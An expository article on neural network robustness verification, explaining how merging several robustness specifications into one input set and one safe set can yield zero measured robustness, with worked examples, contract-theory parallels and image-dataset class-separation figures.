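# Combining several robustness specifications: why merging input sets and safe sets can reduce measured robustness to zero

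## What a robustness specification says

In machine learning, a robustness specification consists of an input set T and a safe set S, and a model meets it if every input in T produces an output in S. Researchers write specifications to rule out cases where a small change to an input produces a wrong or dangerous output. A model in real use usually has to meet many specifications, for instance one for each image in a test set. The simplest method of combining them into a single claim about robustness can give a robustness of zero to a model that meets every specification.

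Here, a neural network is a function f that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. The input might be an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, represented as 784 pixel intensities between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier returns one raw score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities.

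Nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from this difficulty and settles for properties that people can write down, each with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Robustness is the most studied of them. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and require the same classification for all images close to it. In the notation used here, T is the precondition, S is the postcondition, and the specification (T, S) states that

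f(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T.

An adversarial example is an input in T whose output lies outside S. A network meets (T, S) exactly when T contains no adversarial example. The subject became urgent when Szegedy and colleagues discovered that, for nearly every input to a state-of-the-art image classifier, they could find an imperceptibly different input that the classifier got wrong (Wicker, 2021, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*).

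### Choosing the input set

Ideally T would contain every input that a person would regard as equivalent to a reference input x. No formula captures that, so most work uses a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x. The three common distances are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single coordinate; ℓ2, the straight-line distance; and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates.

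Suppose an image has two pixels, both with intensity 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The ℓ∞ ball is then a square with sides of length 0.2, the ℓ2 ball is a disc that touches the square's sides, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond inside the disc.

| Changed image | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance | Balls that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.59, 0.50) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | all three |
| (0.57, 0.55) | 0.07 | 0.086 | 0.12 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
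| (0.58, 0.58) | 0.08 | 0.113 | 0.16 | ℓ∞ only |

The gap grows quickly with more pixels. On a 784-pixel digit, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to shift by 0.1 at once, which is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and an ℓ1 distance of 78.4. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is specified. Wicker notes that researchers usually use the ℓ∞ norm for images and raise ε in steps of 1/255, while in robotics an ℓ2 ball might match the expected position error of a sensor.

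A small ℓ∞ ball also excludes some changes that don't affect what an image shows. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a handwritten 7 with a stray dot in the corner. The dot changes a few pixels a lot, so the dotted image is outside the ball, though any reader would still see a 7. Rotations and contrast changes raise the same problem. A proof of robustness within the ball doesn't cover any of these changes.

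T need not be a ball at all. For a neural network that steers aircraft away from collisions, Katz and colleagues checked a property whose input set covers every encounter in which the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the network's own aircraft is fast. The output condition is that the score for taking no action stays below 1,500. (In that system the lowest score wins.)

Whatever the shape of T, the specification assumes no probability distribution over inputs, as *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) states explicitly. A single bad input in T violates the specification, even if T contains infinitely many others and that input is unlikely to occur in practice.

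### Choosing the safe set

For a classifier, the usual safe set S contains all outputs in which the true class scores highest. One passage in Wicker's thesis describes S as the outputs where the true class is *not* the maximum, but those are the unsafe outputs. A weaker safe set might exclude only one especially dangerous mistake, such as reading a red traffic light as green. For a regression network, which predicts a quantity such as the strength of a concrete mix, S typically contains the predictions within some tolerance of the correct value.

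Sometimes the desired output is an uncertain one. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. No digit is the right answer for these pictures, so they let S contain the outputs in which no class has a confidence above 0.4. They proved that no ℓ∞ perturbation up to ε = 0.06 would cause a confident answer. At ε = 0.10 their method gave no guarantee.

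All these safe sets fit one algebraic form, a convex polytope, which is a region with flat faces:

S = { y : C y + d ≥ 0 }.

Here y is the output vector, C is a matrix and d is a vector. Each row of C, with its entry in d, gives one linear inequality, and y is safe only if all of them hold. Suppose there are three classes and the true class is the first. Its logit must then beat each of the other two, perhaps by some margin δ ≥ 0, a condition that Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, also use. That takes two rows:

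```
C = [ 1  -1   0 ]      d = [ -δ ]
    [ 1   0  -1 ]          [ -δ ]
```

The first row is y₁ − y₂ − δ ≥ 0 and the second is y₁ − y₃ − δ ≥ 0. For the logits (2.0, 1.2, −0.5), the differences are 0.8 and 2.5, so the output is safe when δ = 0. When δ = 1, the first inequality fails and the same output is unsafe, even though the network still predicts the right class. Some work, such as *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), uses a simpler safe set with a single inequality. With three classes, a single inequality could require class 1 to score higher than class 2, but class 3 could still score highest.

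The other two kinds of safe set can also be written as linear inequalities. A prediction y is within τ of a target t when y − t + τ ≥ 0 and −y + t + τ ≥ 0. A confidence cap of 0.4 requires 0.4 − yᵢ ≥ 0 for each class i, where y now denotes the softmax outputs. The cap is not linear in the logits.

Wicker and colleagues point out that this form also covers monotonicity and individual fairness. Monotonicity might mean that a higher income never lowers a credit score, and individual fairness might mean that similar applicants get similar scores. Both properties compare two inputs, so one way to write them is to run two copies of the network and treat the pair of inputs as one input. T then contains the pairs of applicants to compare, and S contains the acceptable pairs of scores, for instance those that differ by at most 0.05.

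### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. It can return a proof that the specification holds, a counterexample (an input in T with an output outside S), or no answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field's annual competition scored these results. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points; a timeout, error or "unknown" earned nothing; and a wrong result lost 150 points.

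A reported violation is easier to check than a claim that the specification holds, because anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claim that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, and the organisers generally did not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

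A method is sound if a specification holds whenever the method reports that it does. It is complete if it can also settle every case given enough time, though a complete tool that hits its time limit still returns no answer. PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, is sound in general and complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero. Wicker instead calls a method complete if it reports a violation only when one exists, so a search for adversarial examples counts as complete but unsound. It is unsound because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the specification holds.

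Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and a failed proof from one of them is equally uninformative. They replace the exact set of outputs that T can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set fits inside S, the specification holds. If part of it lies outside S, that part may consist entirely of outputs that no input produces.

For example, a network could have one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units that each copy x, and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit computes a range of 0 to 1 for both, and so a range of −1 to 1 for their difference. If S is the set of outputs that are at least −0.5, this verifier cannot prove the specification, although the network satisfies it for every input.

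The same problem can arise with input sets. Many methods work only on boxes, so they handle the disc from the two-pixel example by verifying the square that encloses it. A proof for the square also holds for the disc. But a violation at (0.58, 0.58), in a corner of the square outside the disc, is not a violation of the original specification. Such tests are conservative, meaning they may understate robustness but never overstate it.

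### Networks with uncertain weights

So far f has been a single fixed function, and a specification either holds or does not. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that explain the training data D well, which gives the posterior p(w | D). Computing the posterior exactly is generally intractable, so practitioners approximate it, often with a Gaussian distribution or a finite set of samples. Each draw w from the posterior gives an ordinary network fʷ. The outputs of these networks tend to differ where the training data were sparse, and how much they differ serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

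There are two standard ways to carry (T, S) over to such a model. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior meets the specification:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ p(w | D) that fʷ(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T.

The condition "for every x" is inside the probability, so a drawn network counts only if it is safe at every point in T. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* states that computing P_safe exactly is infeasible even for moderately sized networks, because checking a single choice of weights is already NP-complete. In practice, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on P_safe.

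Decision robustness concerns the single decision made from the whole posterior. For a classifier, if all mistakes are equally bad, the best decision is the class with the highest softmax output averaged over the posterior. For regression with squared error, it is the average prediction. The decision is robust if it lies in S for every x in T, so the result is yes or no. An earlier paper, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), deliberately defined its robustness measures without reference to any decision procedure, and P_safe does not depend on one either.

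A small example in Wicker's thesis, with a posterior over five classifiers, shows that the two notions can differ. Three of the classifiers, with probabilities 0.35, 0.21 and 0.10, classify every point in a ball around a test input correctly. The fourth is wrong throughout the ball, and the fifth is right in most but not all of it, so P_safe is 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. The averaged classifier is still correct on the entire ball, so the decision is robust.

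P_safe can also be above one half when the decision is wrong. Suppose that, throughout T, 60% of the posterior gives the true class a softmax output of 0.51 and the other 40% gives it 0.01. P_safe is then 0.6, but the average output for the true class is 0.31, so the decision is wrong everywhere in T. P_safe guarantees a robust decision only when it equals 1, because an average of outputs that all favour the true class must favour it too.

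Which notion matters depends on how people use the model. Wicker and colleagues recommend decision robustness for checking that predictions are correct, and P_safe for studying uncertainty from a lack of data. P_safe is also the natural measure when the deployed model is a random draw. Mohammadi and colleagues study such a case, in which a server combines weights drawn from the posteriors of several participants.

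Each of these definitions takes one pair (T, S), but evaluations usually use several. For an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Wicker and colleagues divided the space of possible encounters into about 1.8 million boxes, each with its own correct advisory and hence its own safe set. They reported that P_safe was above 0.98 for 74% of the boxes. Mohammadi and colleagues also treated each specification separately, but averaged the certified probabilities. Neither the share nor the average is the probability that a single network meets all the specifications. Given k specifications (T₁, S₁), …, (Tₖ, Sₖ), what does it mean for a model to be robust to all of them?

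## Joint satisfaction, the merged specification, and how robustness reaches zero

The literal answer is that the model meets each specification on its own input set:

f(Tᵢ) ⊆ Sᵢ for every i from 1 to k,

where f(Tᵢ) is the set of outputs that f produces on Tᵢ. This condition is joint satisfaction, and verification researchers normally have it in mind when they write a list. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define a specification as a set of properties, each one a pair like (T, S). *AutoSpec* (2024), which presents a method for generating specifications from data, expresses each pair as an implication. An implication demands nothing at inputs that fail its condition, so a specification for an image of a 3 has no bearing on an image of a 7.

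The difficulty is that P_safe takes one pair (T, S), and so does a single call to a typical verifier. Anyone with a list and a tool that accepts one pair has a reason to turn the list into one pair. To cover every input, take the union of the input sets. To accept only outputs that every specification accepts, take the intersection of the safe sets:

T* = T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ and S* = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ.

The pair (T*, S*) is the merged specification. Wicker considers it in a chapter on training Bayesian neural networks to resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks at the same time, and rejects it as a "naive solution". Wicker writes that a proof of the merged specification gives sound information about each component but is "highly conservative", and that robustness is 0 everywhere if the safe sets have no output in common.

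The merged specification requires every input in T* to produce an output that lies in every safe set. It therefore holds exactly when f(Tᵢ) ⊆ Sⱼ for all i and j, which gives k² containments. Joint satisfaction requires only the k containments where i = j. The other k(k − 1) are cross-requirements, under which the inputs of one specification must produce outputs in the safe set of another.

The number of cross-requirements grows quickly with the number of images. For the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, merging produces 100 million containments, of which 99.99 million are cross-requirements. About a tenth of these are harmless because they link images of the same digit, which usually have the same safe set. The other 90 million or so link images of different digits. They require, for example, that every slightly altered 3 be classified as a 7, while the original specification requires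 it to be classified as a 3.

A model that meets the merged specification does meet every specification on the list. Take any i. Since Tᵢ is part of T* and S* is part of Sᵢ,

f(Tᵢ) ⊆ f(T*) ⊆ S* ⊆ Sᵢ.

The converse fails, and a function of a single number is enough to show it.

### A correct function that fails

Let f(x) = x, and suppose that the right output for any input is the input itself. Two specifications each allow the input to vary by 0.1 around a reference value, and accept any output within 0.3 of that value:

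- Specification A has T = [0.9, 1.1] and S = [0.7, 1.3].
- Specification B has T = [1.9, 2.1] and S = [1.7, 2.3].

On A's inputs, f produces outputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which leaves a margin of 0.2 on each side of the safe set. The same is true for B. So f jointly satisfies A and B.

The merged input set is [0.9, 1.1] ∪ [1.9, 2.1]. The merged safe set is the intersection of [0.7, 1.3] and [1.7, 2.3], which is empty. No function can satisfy the merged specification, because every input would need an output in the empty set. The identity function, which is correct everywhere, therefore fails it, as does f(x) = 1000.

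We can check whether looser specifications would solve the problem by replacing the output tolerance of 0.3 with a variable τ. A then accepts outputs within τ of 1, and B accepts outputs within τ of 2.

| Tolerance τ | Safe set of A | Safe set of B | Merged safe set | Functions that meet the merged specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | [0.7, 1.3] | [1.7, 2.3] | empty | none |
| 0.7 | [0.3, 1.7] | [1.3, 2.7] | [1.3, 1.7] | some, but not f(x) = x |
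| 1.1 | [−0.1, 2.1] | [0.9, 3.1] | [0.9, 2.1] | f(x) = x, among others |

The identity function meets both A and B in every row. At τ = 0.7 the merged safe set is no longer empty, but f(1) = 1 lies outside it. No other slope works either. For f(x) = wx, the output at 0.9 must be at least 1.3, so w must be at least 1.44, but the output at 2.1 must be at most 1.7, so w must be at most 0.81.

Some functions do pass at τ = 0.7, such as the constant function f(x) = 1.5. The function f(x) = 1 + x/3 only just passes, with outputs of 1.3 at 0.9 and 1.7 at 2.1, and no steeper straight line passes. The two original specifications required the output to track the input, but the merged specification requires the output to change very little as the input changes.

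The identity function passes only when τ is at least 1.1. At τ = 1.1, A accepts any output from −0.1 to 2.1 for an input near 1, including 2, which is the right answer for B's reference input. In general, a model that gives the right answer at every reference input can meet the merged specification only if the individual specifications are too loose to distinguish the cases, meaning that each safe set also contains the right answers for all the other specifications.

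### Two routes to zero

The identity function fails for different reasons at τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7.

At τ = 0.3 the merged safe set S* is empty, so every model fails the merged specification. This can be checked from the specifications alone, without running a model. If the safe sets are polytopes, their combined inequalities define S*, and a linear program can determine whether any output satisfies them all.

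At τ = 0.7 the merged safe set is not empty, but the model's outputs fall outside it. Every other model of the form wx fails too, so the probability of meeting the merged specification would be zero under any posterior distribution over w. This zero depends on which models are considered, since a model with an adjustable constant term could meet the specification. The linear program would not detect this failure, but running the model on the reference inputs would, because a single output outside S* is enough to show that the model fails.

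Wicker's warning about a robustness of zero concerns empty intersections. The widened example shows that a non-empty intersection is no protection.

Classifiers come close to both routes at once. Safe sets of the form C y + d ≥ 0 include their boundary. Suppose S₁ contains the outputs in which class 1 scores at least as high as every other class, and S₂ does the same for class 2. An output in both sets has y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂ ≥ y₁, so the sets share only outputs in which the two classes tie. If the list covers all ten digits, S* contains only outputs with ten equal logits.

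A network produces such outputs if all the weights and biases in its final layer are zero, because it then returns ten zeros for any image. This network meets the merged specification and each of the original ones, because the definition counts ties as safe. A network that classifies every digit correctly fails the merged specification. Requiring the true class to win by a margin δ > 0 would rule out the all-zero network, but it would also empty the merged safe set, because the conditions y₁ − y₂ ≥ δ and y₂ − y₁ ≥ δ add up to 0 ≥ 2δ, which is impossible.

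A merged specification can also fail to make sense when the safe sets overlap a great deal. Wicker and colleagues trained a network to tell speed limit signs from warning signs, and certified that it stays uncertain about a nonsense sign, with both classes below a confidence of 0.75. An ordinary specification for an image of a speed limit sign requires the network to rank speed limit highest. Many outputs satisfy both conditions, such as a confidence of 0.6 for speed limit and 0.4 for warning. But the merged specification applies both conditions to both images, so the network must also be unsure about a clear speed limit sign and rank speed limit highest for the nonsense sign. A network that is confident about real signs and unsure about nonsense therefore fails, even though the two specifications were meant to secure that behavior.

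### When merging is exact

Merging goes wrong because it ignores which specifications apply to which inputs. The pointwise safe set restores that information. For an input x in T*, let

R(x) = the intersection of all Sᵢ for which x ∈ Tᵢ.

In the example, R(x) is A's safe set when x is near 1 and B's safe set when x is near 2. If x belonged to both input sets, R(x) would be the intersection of the two safe sets.

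A function f jointly satisfies the list exactly when f(x) ∈ R(x) for every x in T*, because both conditions require f(x) ∈ Sᵢ whenever x ∈ Tᵢ. The merged specification instead requires f(x) ∈ S* for every x in T*. S* is always contained in R(x), because S* is the intersection of all the safe sets, while R(x) is the intersection of only those Sᵢ for which x ∈ Tᵢ.

When at least one function jointly satisfies the list, joint satisfaction and the merged specification agree for every function if and only if R(x) = S* at every x in T*.

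If R(x) = S* everywhere on T*, the two conditions are the same. Otherwise, R(x₀) is larger than S* for some input x₀ in T*, so some output y₀ lies in R(x₀) but not in S*. If we change the value at x₀ of any function that jointly satisfies the list to y₀, the new function still jointly satisfies the list because y₀ is acceptable at x₀, but it fails the merged specification because y₀ is outside S*.

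If the assumption that joint satisfaction is possible fails, R(x) is empty at some input. This happens, for example, when two input sets overlap but their safe sets do not. No function then meets either condition, so the two conditions are trivially equivalent.

Neural networks are normally continuous, and changing a continuous function at a single point makes it discontinuous. The result still holds for continuous functions if the input sets are closed, the safe sets are convex, and some continuous function jointly satisfies the list. Norm balls and polytopes meet the conditions on the sets. Because x₀ is a positive distance from every input set that doesn't contain it, only specifications that apply at x₀ can apply close to x₀, so y₀ is acceptable throughout a small neighbourhood of x₀. Within that neighbourhood, the function can move gradually from its old values to y₀ as x approaches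 x₀. Each new output is a weighted average of the old output and y₀, which are both acceptable, so by convexity the new output is acceptable too.

For a narrower family of models, the merged specification and the list can still happen to be equivalent. A constant function, for example, meets the merged specification whenever it meets the list, because both require its single output to lie in every safe set.

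Three cases of exact merging are common enough to be useful:

- If all the safe sets are identical, R(x) is that same set everywhere, and taking the union of the input sets loses nothing. All test images of a 7 can share one specification.
- If all the input sets are identical, every specification applies at every covered input, and taking the intersection of the safe sets loses nothing. A polytope with several inequalities already does this, since each inequality could have been a separate specification on the same T.
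- If one specification has the largest input set and the smallest safe set, it implies the others, and merging simply returns it.

Suppose one specification requires class 7 to win by a logit margin of 1 within a radius of 0.1, and another requires it to win by any margin within 0.05. The first implies the second, so merging them is exact. If the margins are swapped, the network needs a margin of 1 only within the smaller radius, but the merged specification requires it throughout the larger one. Merging is then stricter than the two specifications together, even though both concern the same image and class.

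These cases also qualify Wicker's remark that merging is highly conservative if the properties are "even marginally different", because the effect of merging depends on how they differ. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks that motivate the passage can target the same image with the same correct class, and then the safe sets are identical and merging is exact.

Even an exact merge can be hard to verify efficiently, because the union of two boxes is usually not a box. *AutoSpec* restricts its input sets to boxes and its output sets to intervals partly because current verifiers handle that form efficiently. Enclosing [0.9, 1.1] and [1.9, 2.1] in the single interval [0.9, 2.1] adds inputs such as 1.5, which neither specification covers. For two images of a 7, the smallest enclosing box contains images that take some pixels from one and some from the other, and some of these may not look like a 7. A violation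 at one of these added inputs does not show that the network violates any of the original specifications. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which studies how to verify groups of balls together, identifies the related difficulty of finding balls that can share an analysis without leading to spurious adversarial examples.

### The same formula in contract theory

Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts, which are closely related to robustness specifications, to assemble systems from separately designed components. A contract consists of assumptions about a component's environment and guarantees that hold when those assumptions are met. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines the conjunction of two contracts as the union of their assumptions and the intersection of their guarantees.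 This definition appears to support the merged specification, which combines input sets and safe sets in the same way.

The formula is the same, but the guarantees are different. Incer and colleagues apply it to contracts in canonical form, where the guarantee set includes everything that falls outside the assumptions. To translate this into the present setting, treat each input-output pair (x, y) as one possible behaviour. The canonical guarantee for the specification (Tᵢ, Sᵢ) is then

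Gᵢ = { (x, y) : x ∉ Tᵢ or y ∈ Sᵢ }.

A pair (x, y) lies in all of these sets exactly when y ∈ Sᵢ for every specification that covers x, that is, when y ∈ R(x). The contract formula therefore gives joint satisfaction. Dropping "x ∉ Tᵢ or" from the formula gives the merged specification.

In the original example, the pair (1, 1) is in A's canonical guarantee because the output 1 is in A's safe set, and in B's canonical guarantee because the input 1 is not in B's input set. With the bare safe sets, the pair fails because the output 1 is not in B's safe set.

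Nothing prevents an engineer from putting a contract into canonical form first. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states that every contract is equivalent to its saturated form, which is another name for the same thing. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper on a software tool for calculating with contracts, write the conversion into the conjunction formula, so that each guarantee has to hold only when its own assumptions do. (Readers who consult this literature should know that "merging" there means a different operation, which takes the intersection of the assumptions. Applied to A and B, which share no inputs, it would demand nothing at all.)

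A result from control theory explains why the merged specification comes so naturally. In *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink (2021) prove that joining the assumptions of two contracts and intersecting their guarantees always gives a contract that enforces both. It is the least restrictive such contract if the two contracts have the same assumptions, or if they have the same guarantees for the joined inputs. In their earlier paper, which allowed guarantees about outputs only, the combined contract was the least restrictive one without either condition. The parallel with robustness specifications isn't perfect, because joining assumptions in a linear system means adding spaces of signals, which generally produces more than their union.

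A direct argument shows the same for robustness specifications. Suppose every function that meets a given pair (T, S) also meets the whole list, leaving aside trivial cases where a set is empty or a safe set contains every output. Then T must contain each Tᵢ, because otherwise a function could be safe throughout T and unsafe at an input in Tᵢ that T misses. S must also lie inside each Sᵢ, because if it contained an output outside Sᵢ, the constant function with that output would meet (T, S) and violate (Tᵢ, Sᵢ). So as long as the safe set has to be the same for all inputs, any single pair that guarantees the list is at least as demanding as the merged specification.

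Letting the safe set vary with the input removes this limit. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) starts from a list of input sets and convex output sets. It divides the input space according to which specifications apply, then gives each region a function whose outputs stay within the intersection of the relevant output sets. If the first and third specifications cover an input but the second does not, the output only has to lie in both the first and third output sets. The resulting network architecture therefore keeps the output within R(x). With k specifications there can be up to 2ᵏ regions, although k separate balls produce only k regions plus the uncovered remainder. *ShardNet* (2026) also designs networks whose outputs stay within a safe set that changes with the input, and it requires that set to be non-empty at every input. Some function can satisfy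 all the listed specifications jointly exactly when R(x) is non-empty at every covered input.

Contract theory also contains the opposite of the merged specification. Incer and colleagues define the disjunction of two contracts as the intersection of the assumptions with the union of the guarantees, and mention product lines as an application. Joint satisfaction implies this condition, because an input that belongs to every Tᵢ has an output in every Sᵢ, and therefore in at least one. But the condition is far too weak to test whether a function satisfies every specification in the list. A and B have no inputs in common, so every function passes, including f(x) = 1000. Even when the input sets are identical, an output passes if it meets one specification and violates all the others.

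### Comparison with global robustness

A similar collapse occurs when people extend local robustness to a whole input domain. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class. Boetius and Leue point out that this forces the network to produce the same output for all inputs.

Any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be changed into any other in ten equal steps, with no pixel changing by more than 0.1 in a step. If ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, each image along the way must have the same class as the one before it, so the last image has the same class as the first. This holds for any two images, so the network assigns every image the same class.

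*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by enlarging a single ball until it covers the whole domain, and calls the resulting classifier "practically useless". The paper is about fairness, and its example is a small network that makes hiring decisions from interview score, gender and years of experience. The network accepts a man and a woman with the top score and five years of experience, and rejects a man and a woman with the lowest score and the same experience, so it treats each pair fairly. But if the two pairs were merged into one input set, much as A and B were, a robustness verifier would try to prove that all four applicants get the same decision, and it would fail.

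Global robustness forces one class across the domain because the balls overlap, and overlapping balls must share a class. Merging imposes a common safe set directly, so it can force one class even on balls that are far apart. Joint satisfaction of separate local specifications does not have this effect, because the network can change class in the gaps between the balls, where no specification applies.

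Like R(x), the remedies for global robustness do not require one fixed answer everywhere. Boetius and Leue describe a version that limits how far the outputs may differ when two inputs are close. For example, f(x) = x keeps outputs within 0.1 of each other when the inputs are within 0.1 of each other, yet its output can range over the whole domain. Another version adds an extra class with which the network can mark an input as non-robust, and allows two nearby inputs to be classified differently if either has the mark. A third requires the difference between outputs to stay in proportion to the difference between inputs, so the set of acceptable outputs depends on the inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such conditions relational because they relate several runs of the network, which an ordinary pair (T, S) for a single run cannot express.

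### Is a conservative test at least safe?

The best defence of the merged specification is that it is conservative, since any model that meets it also meets every specification on the list. For a Bayesian neural network, this makes P_safe(T*, S*) a sound lower bound on the probability that a drawn network meets them all. A proof of the merged specification is therefore worth having, and it may save a lot of work when the safe sets are identical.

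Zero is a sound lower bound on the robustness of any model, so it can't be used to compare models. When S* is empty, a classifier that is robust on every test image and one trained on randomly shuffled labels both score zero. A retrained model also scores the same as its predecessor, even if it is worse.

When S* is not empty, models can get different scores, but a better model does not necessarily score higher. At τ = 0.7, the constant function f(x) = 1.5 passes the merged test and the identity function fails, even though both meet A and B and only the identity gives the right answers. Training a model to do well on this test would therefore train it to ignore its input.

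Understating a model's robustness can lead to a less safe decision. Suppose a company has to choose between an old model with known violations and a new one that meets every specification. If the company keeps the old model because the new one's merged score is zero, its product will be less safe than if it had switched.

Merging also differs from the ordinary conservatism of verification tools, which more computing time reduces. A verifier that encloses a disc in a square may fail to prove a true specification, but it can split the square into smaller boxes, discard those outside the disc, and try again. The merged specification is actually false, so more computing time only confirms the failure.

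The verifier may even return a counterexample that passes the usual check of running the model on it. For A and B, it could report the input 1. The model's output is 1, which is correct and violates neither A nor B. But that output is outside the merged safe set, so the check appears to confirm an adversarial example. An engineer who trusted the report would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

The merged specification can still serve as a quick first test if a pass is treated as proof of the whole list and a failure as inconclusive. If the verifier supplies a counterexample x, the engineer can check whether f(x) lies in R(x). If it doesn't, the output violates at least one specification on the list. An output in R(x) but outside S* violates only a cross-requirement. In the example, R(1) is A's safe set, which contains 1, so the reported violation comes entirely from merging.

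## When the specifications themselves conflict

A robustness of zero can also be correct. If two specifications cover the same input and accept no common output there, no model can meet both, whether they are merged or not. The pointwise safe set R(x) intersects only the safe sets that apply at x, so it distinguishes these real conflicts from zeros caused by merging.

A function satisfies every specification in the list exactly when its output lies in R(x) for every covered input x. Such a function exists exactly when R(x) is non-empty for every covered x, because we can then choose an output in R(x) for each covered x and any output elsewhere.

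Suppose two reference points on a line, at 0 and 0.3, belong to different classes. The first specification requires the model's single output score to be −1 or less, and the second requires it to be 1 or more. With a radius of 0.2, the input sets are [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.1, 0.5]. They overlap from 0.1 to 0.2, where no score can satisfy both specifications, so the conflict is real. With a radius of 0.1, the input sets are [−0.1, 0.1] and [0.2, 0.4], which don't overlap, so R(x) is never empty. The merged safe set is empty at both radii, so the merged specification gives a measured robustness of zero each time.

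Two balls of radius r in the same norm overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart, because the midpoint then lies in both.

If even two specifications conflict, no model can meet all of them, but a model may still meet most. Suppose the example gains a third reference point at 0.6, in the same class as the first, and every radius is 0.2. The middle specification then conflicts with both neighbours, so a model does best by meeting the other two. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) computes unavoidable losses of this kind for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The lower bound on the loss rises as the allowed perturbation grows.

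### Networks of limited slope

A network may be unable to meet all the specifications in a list even if R(x) is never empty. With a radius of 0.1, the score in the example must rise from −1 at the input 0.1 to 1 at the input 0.2, which takes an average slope of 2/0.1 = 20. A network whose slope never exceeds 10 therefore fails, and so does every draw from a posterior over such networks.

| Radius | Gap between the balls | Smallest sufficient slope limit |
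|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.15 | none (the balls touch) | no function works |
| 0.20 | none (the balls overlap) | no function works |

Slope limits are common in this field. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) mostly uses classifiers built on functions with a slope of at most 1, because a robustness guarantee for them is easy to compute. But a slope limit can conflict with fitting the training data when differently labelled points are close together. As *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out, a classifier that makes no training errors must then have a large slope near those points.

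The required margin matters as much as the slope. A network with a slope limit of 1 can put both balls of radius 0.1 on the correct side of zero, but only with scores of about −0.05 and 0.05, so it fails because the specifications require −1 and 1. If a specification sets a fixed margin or a minimum confidence, its author should check that the chosen family of networks can reach it.

### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

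For image classifiers, whether the specifications conflict depends on the distance between the closest images with different labels. This distance has to exceed 2ε so that the balls of radius ε around the two images don't overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance in four datasets and compared it with the ε that researchers usually use. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes).

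| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The balls do not overlap at the usual radii. SVHN comes closest to an overlap, and the specifications for some of its training images would conflict at a radius of 0.047.

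These figures leave out a few bad examples. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs, each with one copy labelled cat and the other dog. Each pair conflicts at any radius, including zero. Yang and colleagues removed only three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, too few to noticeably affect average accuracy. But no model could meet every specification on a list that included both copies of the duplicate.

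Yang and colleagues also proved that separated classes allow a robust classifier with a moderate slope. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest image of each class, divides it by r, and predicts the class with the lowest result. An image has a result of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by up to r changes each result by at most 1, so the result for its own class is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. The prediction is therefore correct everywhere within r of the image, except for possible ties at a distance of exactly r.

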